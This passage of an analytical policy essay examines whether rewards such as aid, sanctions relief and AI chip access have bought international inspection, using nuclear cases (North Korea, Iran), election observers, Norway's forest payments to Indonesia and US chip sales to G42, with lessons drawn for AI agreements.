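No member left the treaty to ask for the same terms in the decade after India's exemption, as some should have if rewarding one holdout reliably created others. Pakistan, which had also stayed outside the treaty, asked Washington for a similar agreement and didn't get one. I think members probably stayed because few states could expect what India got, since the United States wanted India as a partner against China. The holdout argument therefore seems strongest for parties whose participation the inducing party needs. This is a problem for AI agreements, because an agreement without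 the United States or China would achieve little, and both governments know it.

### When the benefit helps the forbidden project

So far, H, the value of the forbidden activity in the inequality qP ≥ D + H, has not depended on what the inducing party offers, but some benefits increase it. Suppose a state receives aid (P) of 10 each year, its trust in the promise (q) is 0.6, D is 3 and H is 2. It accepts inspectors in the first year because 6 is more than 5. If each year's aid makes a secret weapons programme easier and adds 1 to H, D + H rises to 6 in the second year, when the state still accepts, and to 7 in the third, when it expels the inspectors.

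India's 1974 nuclear test is the classic example. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, without international inspections. One case can't show how often this happens, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across many countries.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that this help provides knowledge and materials that make a weapons programme cheaper, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to start one.

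Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, pointed out that this research had left out the most widely available source of help, the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme. The programme trains scientists and supplies equipment to member states. Much of its work, such as treating cancer or controlling crop pests, has little to do with weapons, but some of it concerns the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent reactor fuel.

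Brown and Kaplow collected data on the agency's projects and tested whether they predicted which states pursued nuclear weapons after 1972. Fuel-cycle aid did predict this, and the effect was large enough to matter for policy. The finding is awkward for the agency because its aid is part of what states receive for giving up nuclear weapons.

The most serious objection is that a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to request training in uranium processing, so the aid would predict weapons programmes even if it contributed nothing to them. Researchers can allow for wealth and past conflicts, but not for a secret intention they can't measure. Very few states have started weapons programmes since 1972, so the estimates also depend on a handful of countries and on how researchers date their programmes.

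Hymans (2011) disputes the mechanism, arguing that civil nuclear cooperation can "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build weapons. Foreign contacts give its scientists more power over their own careers, including the chance to leave, and a weapons programme needs them to stay. His main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, so we don't know how often the loss of scientists outweighs what the remaining ones learn.

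Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, later found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Such programmes add technical skill, but they also attract foreign attention, which makes secret weapons work easier to discover. A country that relies on imported fuel and reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller credits these restraints largely to governments that feared nuclear energy would spread weapons and acted to prevent it. His finding is compatible with Brown and Kaplow's, since a country can run a power station without learning to make the fuel.

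Miller's second restraint also changes the example above. Aid that raises H by 1 a year does not harm verification if it makes the state dependent on further aid worth at least as much, provided the supplier will really cut off the further aid.

The IAEA's aid often lacked that condition. In 2009 GAO listed aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to others that had no comprehensive safeguards agreement or no Additional Protocol in force. When the agency's board cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran, several developing countries complained that others were using the programme as a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. The countries that complained regarded the aid as a right. Western diplomats answered that the board could not support projects that might lead to weapons.

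Brown and Kaplow's result is therefore evidence about a benefit that many states received without opening anything new to inspectors, and it provides little evidence about aid that stops when access stops. It is still a reason to choose the benefit carefully. In AI, chips and training for engineers resemble fuel-cycle aid because a state could use them for a forbidden training run, while a finished medical product built on AI is more like a cancer-treatment machine.

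### Leaders who invited observers and cheated

Election observers are foreigners a government lets in to watch the campaign, the voting and the count. In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States to send some, and both refused. By 2006 observers attended more than 80 percent of the world's elections, according to *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011). Many of the governments that invited them meant to cheat. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia both invited observers.

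Hyde explains this as a problem of information. Powerful states wanted to support countries that were becoming democratic, but they could not easily tell sincere leaders from those willing to rig an election, whom she calls pseudo-democrats. From the early 1960s, some sincere leaders invited observers to show they were sincere. At the end of the Cold War, democracies began to receive much more aid and international standing, and leaders who meant to cheat began inviting observers too. Once nearly every sincere government was inviting observers, outsiders took a refusal as a sign of fraud.

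By then, a cheating leader who refused observers was almost certain to lose the benefits, while one who invited them might keep them. Suppose the benefits are worth 10 to the leader, and having observers takes away 2 through lost votes and extra effort to hide the fraud. If observers catch half of all cheats, inviting them is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. The leader should invite them unless the chance of being caught is above 80 percent.

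In Hyde's data, the change is clearest in elections that people expected to be unfair. Observers attended 10 percent of these elections from 1960 to 1989 and 69 percent from 1990 to 2006.

Donors did sometimes make their aid depend on election observers' verdicts. The United States, France, Germany and the European Commission suspended aid to Togo in early 1993. Its ruler, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, agreed to hold an election that year but allowed only 45 days to prepare, and most of the major observer groups withdrew in protest. Observers also criticised the 1998 election. The European Union did not resume full cooperation until 2007, when Togo held its first credible election. The money was enough to get observers invited, but for 14 years it did not produce an honest election.

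Egypt had much less to gain from inviting observers. It was strategically important to the United States and received American aid regardless, and in 2005 it refused observers despite American pressure. Iran and Malaysia, which relied little on Western aid, also did not invite them.

Judith Kelley, another political scientist who studies election monitoring, gives more credit to campaigners who promoted the practice. Hyde replies that the invitations came first. The United Nations was still turning them down in the 1980s because it thought monitoring would violate members' sovereignty, and most campaigning for observation came after the Cold War. I find Hyde's argument persuasive about how the practice began, but it doesn't separate the effect of aid from the effect of prestige, which leaders gained or lost along with the money.

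### What an invitation stopped proving

Hyde counted a report as negative if observers questioned who had won or seriously questioned the legitimacy of the process. At least one observer group issued a negative report on about 35 percent of the elections observed between 1995 and 2005. Some of the other 65 percent may also have been flawed, since some groups rarely criticise anyone and even good observers miss problems.

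Inviting election observers seems to have improved a government's reputation even when their report was negative. Hyde compared observers' reports with Polity scores, which rate how democratic a country is from −10 to 10. Inviting observers was associated with a rise of 1.7 points, and a negative report took away only about 0.9. On these figures, a government that invited observers and received a negative report still scored about 0.8 points higher than one that held an election without them. Some of that gain may be deserved, because governments that invite observers may also be allowing more competition. But it is roughly what critics mean when they say that inducements produce the appearance of openness.

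When almost everyone accepts inspection, acceptance is only weak evidence of compliance. Suppose 50 governments are honest and 50 cheat. All the honest governments accept inspectors, who catch half of the cheats they visit and never accuse an honest government.

| | Before the inducement | After the inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats that accept | 5 | 45 |
| Chance that a government that accepts is honest | 91% | 53% |
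| Chance that a government that accepts and passes is honest | 95% | 69% |
| Cheats that inspectors catch, on average | 2.5 | 22.5 |

Before the inducement, a government's acceptance of inspection was good evidence that it was honest. Afterwards, acceptance raises the chance that a government is honest only from 50 to 53 percent, so anyone who still treats it as proof will be wrong almost half the time. But inspectors catch nine times as many cheats, because the inducement leads more cheating governments to let them in. Whether this counts as backfiring depends on whether donors pay for acceptance or for the result of the inspection.

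### Whether observers made cheating harder

Inspection can catch cheating afterwards, but Hyde also tested whether observers prevented fraud by being present. Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which fraud was widespread and the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, was responsible for most of it. The observation mission's organisers gave each team a list of polling stations, chosen with little information beyond location. Hyde argues that this choice was close to random, so any difference between visited and unvisited stations should come from the visits.

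In the first round, Kocharian averaged 54 percent at stations without observers and about 6 points less at stations with them. Observers visited about 42 percent of stations, so they may have lowered his national share by about 2.5 points. He officially received 49.48 percent, just under the 50 percent he needed to avoid a runoff. He won the runoff, but his share was again lower, by about 4 points, at stations that observers had visited only in the first round, which suggests that the officials there remained cautious.

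Observers did not visit stations quite at random. They reached about 70 percent of those in Yerevan, the capital, but only about a quarter in the region of Shirak. If Kocharian was less popular in the capital, his lower vote share there would look like an effect of the observers. When Hyde allowed for whether a station was urban and whether it was near Nagorno-Karabakh, Kocharian's home region, the gap shrank only to 5.5 points. That makes the regional explanation less likely but doesn't rule out every difference between the places.

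For Indonesia's 2004 presidential election, Hyde worked with the Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, to assign observers to villages at random. Few people expected serious fraud. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, received more votes in the villages assigned observers. Hyde's best explanation is that some stations closed early when nobody was watching, before Megawati's less enthusiastic supporters had turned up. She lost the election and left office peacefully. Observers had reduced Kocharian's vote but did not reduce Megawati's. Hyde's theory requires this difference, because inviting observers has to hurt cheats more than honest leaders. Two elections in such different countries are only a small test of the theory.

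### Where the cheating went

The Armenian result could also mean that Kocharian's supporters moved their ballot-stuffing from visited stations to unvisited ones, which would have produced the gap Hyde found even if total fraud had stayed the same. Observers did not announce their routes in advance, which made this harder to plan.

In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln found some movement of this kind during Ghana's 2008 voter registration, when parties could add ineligible people to the rolls. Ghanaian observers, whom the researchers had helped assign at random, reduced suspicious increases in registration where they went, but some of the suspicious registration moved to nearby places without observers.

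Leaders can also cheat at a different time or by a different method. Hyde describes how leaders turned to manipulation that observers were less likely to catch, and how observers improved their methods in response. Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno, in *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012), found that visits by reputable monitors tended to precede declines in the rule of law, administrative quality and media freedom. They think leaders who could no longer stuff ballot boxes safely relied more on courts, officials and broadcasters. This is the best evidence that inspection itself can do harm, because a captured court causes damage long after election day. But it is only a correlation, and reputable monitors may choose countries whose institutions are already in trouble.

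Governments can also invite friendlier observers. Russia objected to observers from the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), who had criticised elections in several former Soviet states. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet states, began sending its own observers, who praised elections that the OSCE had condemned. In 2003 a Russian non-governmental organisation with almost the same name as the Commonwealth's monitoring body also began observing elections, and issued nearly identical reports. A government could then cite two favourable reports in response to the OSCE's critical one.

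These tactics did not defeat observers completely. Hyde points out that negative reports would have disappeared if they had, but the reports continued as more cheats invited observers. An AI developer could similarly hire a lenient auditor, or move a forbidden training run to a data centre outside the agreement. The party offering the inducement can make this harder by paying only for inspectors it has approved and letting them choose where to go, as the American audit board did when it kept its choice of Chinese audit firms secret until the agreement was signed.

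## Whether each side keeps paying and keeps admitting inspectors

If the inspected side is paid first, it may turn inspectors away the following year, and the inspections then achieve little even if inspectors can choose where to go. If it grants access first, the paying side learns its secrets and can then refuse to pay. Two governments that both want the bargain may therefore fail to agree on who goes first.

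Suppose full access is worth 15 to the inducing party and costs the inspected party 9, and they agree on a payment of 12, so each gains 3. Each also expects to gain another 1 from later dealings, such as trade, as long as nobody cheats. If the payment comes first, the inspected party can save 9 by then refusing access, and it loses only the 1 from later dealings. If full access comes first, the inducing party can save 12 by refusing to pay, and it also loses only 1.

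Small instalments help, as they did in the uranium deal, because they leave less to gain by cheating. If the two sides divide the deal into twelve equal steps, the inducing party pays 1 before each visit, and each visit costs the inspected party 0.75. Even at the last step, the inspected party would save 0.75 by cheating but lose later dealings worth at least 1. The inducing party never risks more than one payment, and it owes nothing after a visit.

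Suppose one hidden site accounts for 6 of the inspected party's total loss of 9. The two sides agree on a price of 7 for that site and leave it until last.

| Exchange | Who goes first | Gain from cheating | Loss from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Inducing party | 9 | 1 | Inspected party closes its doors |
| Everything at once | Inspected party | 12 | 1 | Inducing party keeps the money |
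| One of twelve equal steps | Inducing party | 0.75 | At least 1 | Exchange continues |
| Hidden site | Inducing party | 6 | 1 | Inspected party keeps the site closed |
| Hidden site | Inspected party | 7 | 1 | Inducing party keeps the money |

Dealing with the hidden site first doesn't solve this. The inspected party would still gain 2 from the other sites, so its loss from cheating would rise to 3, which is less than the 6 it would save.

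The two sides also can't divide this step into smaller ones, because once inspectors know where the site is, they know much of what the inspected party wanted to hide, and they can't unlearn it. A neutral bank could hold the 7 and release it when inspectors confirmed that they had been inside. That would protect the inspected party from non-payment, but not from whatever its rival might do with the location.

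### North Korea's frozen reactor

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first admitted inspectors under it in 1992. The inspectors' analysis suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it declared, so they asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, but North Korea refused. In May 1994 it also unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out the reactor's history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

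Under the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, North Korea would freeze its reactor, its plutonium-separation plant, a fuel factory and two unfinished reactors, and the IAEA would monitor the freeze. In return, North Korea would receive two power reactors by 2003. Until the first was ready, it would also receive heavy fuel oil, with 50,000 tonnes in 1995 and 500,000 tonnes a year after that. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the Framework postponed inspection of the suspected nuclear waste sites for at least five years. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past nuclear work until it was due to receive the new reactors' key nuclear components.

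Only part of the deal could therefore be split into yearly exchanges. North Korea received oil for each year it maintained the freeze, and either side could stop without losing much. The full accounting could not be split this way because it would show how much plutonium North Korea might already have. The negotiators tied it to the largest payment, reactors that would cost about $4.6 billion.

The yearly exchange lasted eight years, though the oil often came late. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014), by two analysts at the research service of the US Congress, puts American spending through KEDO, the international consortium that supplied the oil and was building the reactors, at $404 million. The report shows yearly spending rising from $9.5 million in 1995 to $90.5 million in 2002. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon throughout.

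The IAEA never began its accounting of North Korea's nuclear material. In September 2000 it estimated that the work would take three to four years. The accounting had to be finished before KEDO delivered the first key reactor components, which KEDO later planned to do in mid-2005, so it had to start by mid-2002 at the latest. By then the IAEA had held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea, which would not even discuss a programme of work. The reactors were late too, and KEDO poured the first concrete for them only in August 2002.

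In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO suspended oil deliveries starting in December. North Korea replied that it would lift the freeze because the oil had stopped. On 22 December it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors out.

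North Korea kept denying the enrichment programme for years, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. If it was already working on enrichment in 2002, it broke the deal first. But stopping the oil also ended the inspections that were working, at the plants where North Korea could make plutonium soonest. The Bush administration argued that more oil would have rewarded a government for honouring the agreement in one place while cheating in another. KEDO could have reduced the oil shipments instead of suspending them, so that North Korea still had something to lose by expelling the inspectors.

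### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ni

Four years earlier, American intelligence had similar suspicions about a huge underground site near the village of Kumchang-ni, 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. Congress then made $35 million for fuel oil conditional on the president certifying that North Korea was not doing nuclear work outside the agreement. North Korea reportedly asked for $300 million to let Americans see the site, and later for a million tonnes of food.

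American negotiators answered that they would not pay for access and that food aid depended only on need. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, North Korea then agreed on 16 March 1999 to a visit in May and further visits later. As part of the same agreement, the United States agreed to start a project run by American charities to help North Korea grow potatoes.

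Six days later the State Department announced 100,000 tonnes of food aid, and on 17 May, the day before the American team set out, it announced another 400,000. Press reports had described a confidential document promising 500,000 tonnes for the inspection, which equals the sum of the two announcements. But the United States had also pledged 500,000 tonnes in 1998 without receiving an inspection in return. Its total for 1999 was 600,000, so the visit may have brought North Korea only an extra 100,000.

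That difference affects whether the visit can be counted as a purchase. Manyin and Nikitin's figures for 1999 imply a price of about $320 a tonne. At that price, 500,000 tonnes cost $160 million, about half of what North Korea had first asked for, while 100,000 tonnes cost $32 million. American officials later said the North Koreans saw even the potato project partly as compensation for the inspection.

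The 14 Americans spent parts of three days at the site. They measured and filmed all the underground areas, crossing them several times by a route they chose themselves. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's conclusion that the team found a large unfinished complex, almost all of it bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. Sceptics noted that satellites had seen more vehicles and people there before the visit. The State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage when relevant equipment would be there. A second team found the tunnels unchanged in May 2000, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

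North Korea could reveal this secret with little harm to itself, unlike what it was hiding at the waste sites. The visit may even have helped it, since Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) quotes North Korea's state news agency boasting that the openness had embarrassed the United States. The visit shows that a government will open a suspected site for quite a small benefit when the site is empty, but it provides little evidence about how large the benefit must be when the government has something to hide there.

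### Soil samples in 2008

North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The following February it accepted a new offer of aid in instalments from the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. It would first shut its Yongbyon nuclear site in return for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It would then disable the plants and declare all its nuclear activities in return for up to 950,000 tonnes more, in oil or in goods of equal value such as steel. The United States also promised to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

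In return for these instalments, North Korea had completed eight of the eleven agreed steps to disable the plants by January 2009. It slowed the work several times when it thought the oil deliveries were falling behind, as one would expect of a party careful never to get too far ahead of the other side.

Verification was harder to arrange. In June 2008 North Korea declared about 15 plutonium facilities. The United States then insisted that the declaration was incomplete without a detailed plan for checking it, and in July it proposed access on request to any site in the country. North Korea called this coercive. It also objected, correctly, that the October 2007 agreement had not required a verification plan at that stage. When the United States did not remove it from the terrorism list in August, North Korea stopped disabling the plants and began to restore them. Pacific Forum's *deja vu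 all over again* (2008) records North Korea's complaint that Washington was "moving the goal posts".

On 11 October the two governments announced a compromise, and the United States removed North Korea from the list. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., NK Agree on Draft Verification Plan* reports that, in a change from July, inspectors could enter undeclared sites only by "mutual consent" and part of the agreement was verbal. American officials said the verbal part included sampling, which means taking material from equipment or the ground for analysis.

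In December the six governments met to put sampling in writing, and North Korea refused. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, estimated that they had already agreed on about 80 percent of the plan. The rest concerned how much plutonium North Korea had made, which samples could help to show and which had also been the question at the waste sites in 1992. Koh Yu-hwan, a South Korean specialist quoted by PBS (2008), expected North Korea to keep sampling as a bargaining chip until the end of the talks. North Korea had good reason to wait, because it could not take back a sample the way it could restart a disabled reactor.

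The United States had little left to withhold by then. It had already granted the delisting in return for a partly verbal promise, and it finished delivering its 200,000 tonnes of oil that month. When American officials said the remaining shipments would stop, Russia said it was surprised, and both Russia and China said they would continue their shipments. The Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* reports that a North Korean source said disablement would continue for now because Chinese and Russian aid was still arriving. Japan had sent nothing because of an older dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens.

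North Korea had received about 745,000 of the million tonnes of oil when the talks broke down in spring 2009. In April it launched a long-range rocket, the UN Security Council condemned the launch, and North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors. That dispute, not the oil, caused the final break. North Korea tested a second bomb in May.

### Food for inspectors in 2012

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea announced a simpler exchange. The United States would send 240,000 tonnes of food, mainly for young children and pregnant women, under close monitoring. North Korea would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at Yongbyon, and let the IAEA return to check that the enrichment had stopped.

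The two governments published statements that did not match. In the U.S. State Department's *US Statement on US-DPRK Bilateral Discussions* (2012), the pause covered all nuclear activities at Yongbyon, and inspectors would also confirm that the old reactor was disabled. For Yongbyon, the North Korean statement mentioned only enrichment, which would pause only "while productive dialogues continue". Neither statement mentioned satellites, although American negotiators had reportedly warned in 2011 that they would treat a satellite launch as a violation.

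On 16 March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite, using the same rocket technology as a long-range missile. It went ahead on 13 April, and the United States suspended its side of the deal before any American food had arrived or the inspectors had returned.

Better drafting might have removed the dispute over satellites, but it would not have made the food more attractive. At the average cost of American food aid in 2008, the 240,000 tonnes the United States offered would have been worth about $150 million. North Korea could also get food from China, which had historically asked for little monitoring. Manyin and Nikitin report that 372,000 tonnes of food aid reached the country in 2012 and that China supplied nearly two thirds of it, about as much as the American offer.

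Food aid followed a similar pattern. When China and South Korea increased their donations in the mid-2000s, North Korea restricted the World Food Programme, the UN agency whose staff checked where the food went. When South Korean aid stopped in 2008, North Korea turned back to the United States and accepted broader monitoring. This fits the leverage view of trade better than the idea that aid gradually makes a government more open.

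### Iran's sanctions relief

North Korea's agreements with the United States mostly traded goods for access. Iran's July 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China instead offered relief from sanctions, which the other side could reimpose. Iran put about two thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) into storage and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. It admitted inspectors under the Additional Protocol and let them monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. The agreement set a 24-day limit for settling disputes between Iran and the inspectors over access to undeclared sites.

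Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to act first, but the deal limited its risk. The main sanctions ended in January 2016, on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed the first nuclear steps. The US Treasury estimated that Iran would gain access to a little over $50 billion in frozen funds, and it could also sell more oil. Most of the deal was reversible. Iran could take its centrifuges out of storage if the relief stopped, and the other governments could bring back UN sanctions if Iran cheated. However, Iran could not take back what the inspectors had learned.

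The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Donald Trump objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal left out missiles. Iran's oil exports fell steeply because buyers and banks feared American penalties. The European governments stayed in the deal and set up a payment channel called INSTEX to keep some trade going, but it completed only one transaction. The other parties could not replace the economic benefits Iran had lost, which depended mainly on the United States.

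Iran still let the inspectors stay. It kept to the limits on enrichment for about a year, then exceeded them in stages, and it continued to apply the Additional Protocol until February 2021. It may have hoped that a new American president would restore sanctions relief. Refusing inspection would also have made an attack or new UN sanctions more likely, so admitting inspectors had some value to Iran even without sanctions relief.

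When Iran reduced the IAEA's access in February 2021, it offered to let the agency's cameras keep recording at several sites while Iran held the recordings. It would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions within three months and otherwise erase them. This came close to solving the problem of which side acts first, because Iran could prove its conduct later without revealing anything before sanctions were lifted. Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement, but the sanctions remained and the agency never received the full set of recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras.

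The attacks of June 2025 made disclosure much riskier. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked that day and the visit never took place. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The plant closely resembles the hidden site in the example. If inspectors report where it is, another government may bomb it, and no later payment could undo that.

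When inspectors returned to undamaged sites in late 2025, Iran approved their visits one at a time. A new law gave its Supreme National Security Council a say in every request, a foreign ministry spokesman said in ABNA's *Grossi*. The second war, which began in February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear sites.

The problem of order came up openly in the peace talks. On 17 June Trump signed a ceasefire memorandum that gave the two sides 60 days to settle their hardest disputes, including the fate of Iran's uranium. Arnsdorf and DeYoung report in *Vance says Iran agrees to nuclear inspections, as under Obama deal* that Vice-President JD Vance announced on 22 June that Iran had accepted inspections. The same day, the US Treasury waived sanctions on Iranian oil for the 60 days. Two days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit inspectors, according to The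 Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Iran's position was that its key sites would stay closed until a final deal.

The waiver was only a small part of the reward, because it would raise the price of Iranian oil only modestly, but the sites that the United States wanted inspected were some of the most sensitive in Iran. The United States also could not deliver the whole reward alone. European governments had brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, and lifting them requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, told The National, in *IAEA inspections at bombed Iranian nuclear sites key to lifting sanctions* (2026), that she would be surprised if Iran did not make the inspectors' return depend on sanctions relief. She also warned that Iran might delay access, either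 as a negotiating tactic or to move some of its uranium.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, proposed resuming access through "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, rejected this. He told an interviewer that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's demands had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Small steps could still work for undamaged facilities, but they are less likely to work for the missing uranium, because telling inspectors where it is would also reveal its location to anyone planning to attack it.

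### Norway's payments to Indonesia

Norway avoided half of the problem by paying after the results. In a letter of intent of May 2010, it promised Indonesia up to $1 billion to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from clearing forests and draining peatland. Smaller sums would help Indonesia prepare, but most of the money would come only after independent experts had verified a fall in emissions.

This protected Norway from paying for nothing and left Indonesia with most of the risk. In 2020, ten years after the letter, Norway announced the first payment for results, about $56 million for 11.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at $5 a tonne. The two governments then negotiated over how to transfer the money. It had still not arrived in September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement, citing Norway's failure to pay. Norway said the talks had been making progress. The two countries signed a new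 agreement a year later, and Norway then paid the $56 million.

Indonesia risked little by disclosing information about its forests, because satellites can photograph them with or without an agreement. It also had little to lose by leaving, since a payment of $56 million could not have mattered much to the government as a whole when palm oil exports alone brought in more than $20 billion a year. A larger or faster payment might have kept Indonesia in the agreement, but the quick renewal suggests that both governments still wanted it and that the delay was much of the reason Indonesia left.

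### Who stopped first

| Episode | What ended it | Main source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, 2002 | Suspected secret enrichment, then the end of the oil | Inspected party, though late deliveries had weakened the deal |
| Six-party talks, 2008–09 | Refusal of written sampling, then the rocket launch | Both, since Washington added a condition early and North Korea backed away from a reported promise |
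| Food for inspectors, 2012 | Satellite launch | Lack of interest in the benefit |
| Iran, 2018–21 | Return of American sanctions, then reduced access | Inducing party |
| Norway and Indonesia, 2021 | Unpaid results | Inducing party |

The judgment on 2012 is the least certain. North Korea may have wanted the food and believed that a satellite launch was allowed, in which case the failure came from an ambiguous agreement. But it had reportedly heard the American warning, and it went ahead knowing that it would probably lose the food. The table omits the visits to Kumchang-ni because North Korea gave the access it had promised. Iran's refusals since June 2025 are also hard to classify, because the military attacks changed what Iran stood to lose by admitting inspectors.

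The United States left the Iran deal because a new president rejected his predecessor's bargain, and Norway's payment to Indonesia stalled because the two bureaucracies could not agree on how to transfer it. Neither case quite fits the example, in which the inducing party stops paying once it has the information it wanted. Like Iraq in the 1990s, an inspected party therefore has to judge whether the other government will be able and willing to pay years later, even if that government is sincere when it signs. Instalments limit how much each side loses if the deal breaks down, but they can't commit the next president to it.

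## Whether access to AI chips has bought verification from states

The United States controls exports of the best AI chips. A large data centre takes years to fill and then needs newer chips, so the United States can usually withhold a later delivery. Since 2025 it has offered chips on conditions to the United Arab Emirates and China. The main Emirati buyer accepted the conditions and announced plans for further checks. Chinese companies could have bought hundreds of thousands of chips but ordered few.

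### What the Emirates accepted

The main Emirati buyer is G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, along with its cloud computing division, Core42. American officials feared that G42's chips, or computing time on them, would end up with Chinese companies. In late 2023 G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, accompanied by an assurance agreement.

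Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, has said that the UAE signed this agreement and that it led to a "regulated technology environment", according to The National. This is a set of controls for the data centres that hold American chips, including limits on who can enter or log in, staff screening and continuous monitoring. Neither government appears to have published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether American officials may enter the buildings and read the logs themselves or may only ask G42 for reports.

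In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to G42 and up to 35,000 to the Saudi company Humain. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor compliance. The Emirati ambassador in Washington announced in May 2026 that the first Nvidia chips had arrived.

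On 23 February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a further system that would confirm where the chips are and continuously record who controls them and what they are doing. Cryptographic tracking would measure how much work the chips do and help show that the work was authorised. The next day Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised the plan before a House committee. Combs quotes him in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* as saying that the plan was voluntary and could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper use of G42's computers.

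The plan may have been less voluntary than it seemed. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* links it to assurances that American export approvals already required, and a company that needs more approvals has an obvious reason to volunteer. Helberg was also describing a system that G42 planned but had not yet built.

| Check | Who would see the result | Public evidence |
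|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the 35,000 chips | Bureau of Industry and Security | The Commerce Department described them in general terms |
| Controls inside the data centres | G42, and perhaps both governments | G42 and Core42 describe them |
| Tracking of chips and their use | American officials, according to Helberg | G42 announced a plan |
| Watching trade for smuggling | An American export control officer in the UAE, with Emirati authorities | A published American rule describes it |

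The strongest evidence therefore concerns an official who watches for smuggling. The evidence for more ambitious checks inside the data centres comes from statements by G42 and American officials, none of which describes an American inspector entering a data centre.

### Licence-free chips until April 2027

In July 2026 the United States greatly increased the reward it offered the United Arab Emirates. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows G42 and Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence. Their permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or obtain a renewal. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, received the same access with no expiry date.

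Licences matter for verification because the government can attach conditions to them, as it did in November 2025. Chips that arrive without a licence carry no such conditions, and the July rule does not require G42 to admit inspectors. Al Kaissi denied that G42 would now relax its security, and said it would still carry out what it had designed. He may be right, but unless the assurance agreement requires this, G42's main reason to keep the promise is its wish to renew its access.

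The expiry date gives G42 a fairly strong incentive to keep good records and show them to American officials, even after it has its first chips. To renew, G42 would apply to the Bureau, which considers an applicant's record of compliance. The commerce secretary would then decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

It is much less clear how G42 could become American. EnterpriseAM reports that experts on export controls had never seen such a clause. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American company. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about a sale. A sale could hurt G42 more than any inspection, because it sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep control of their data, and American investigators with a warrant can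 demand data that an American company holds abroad.

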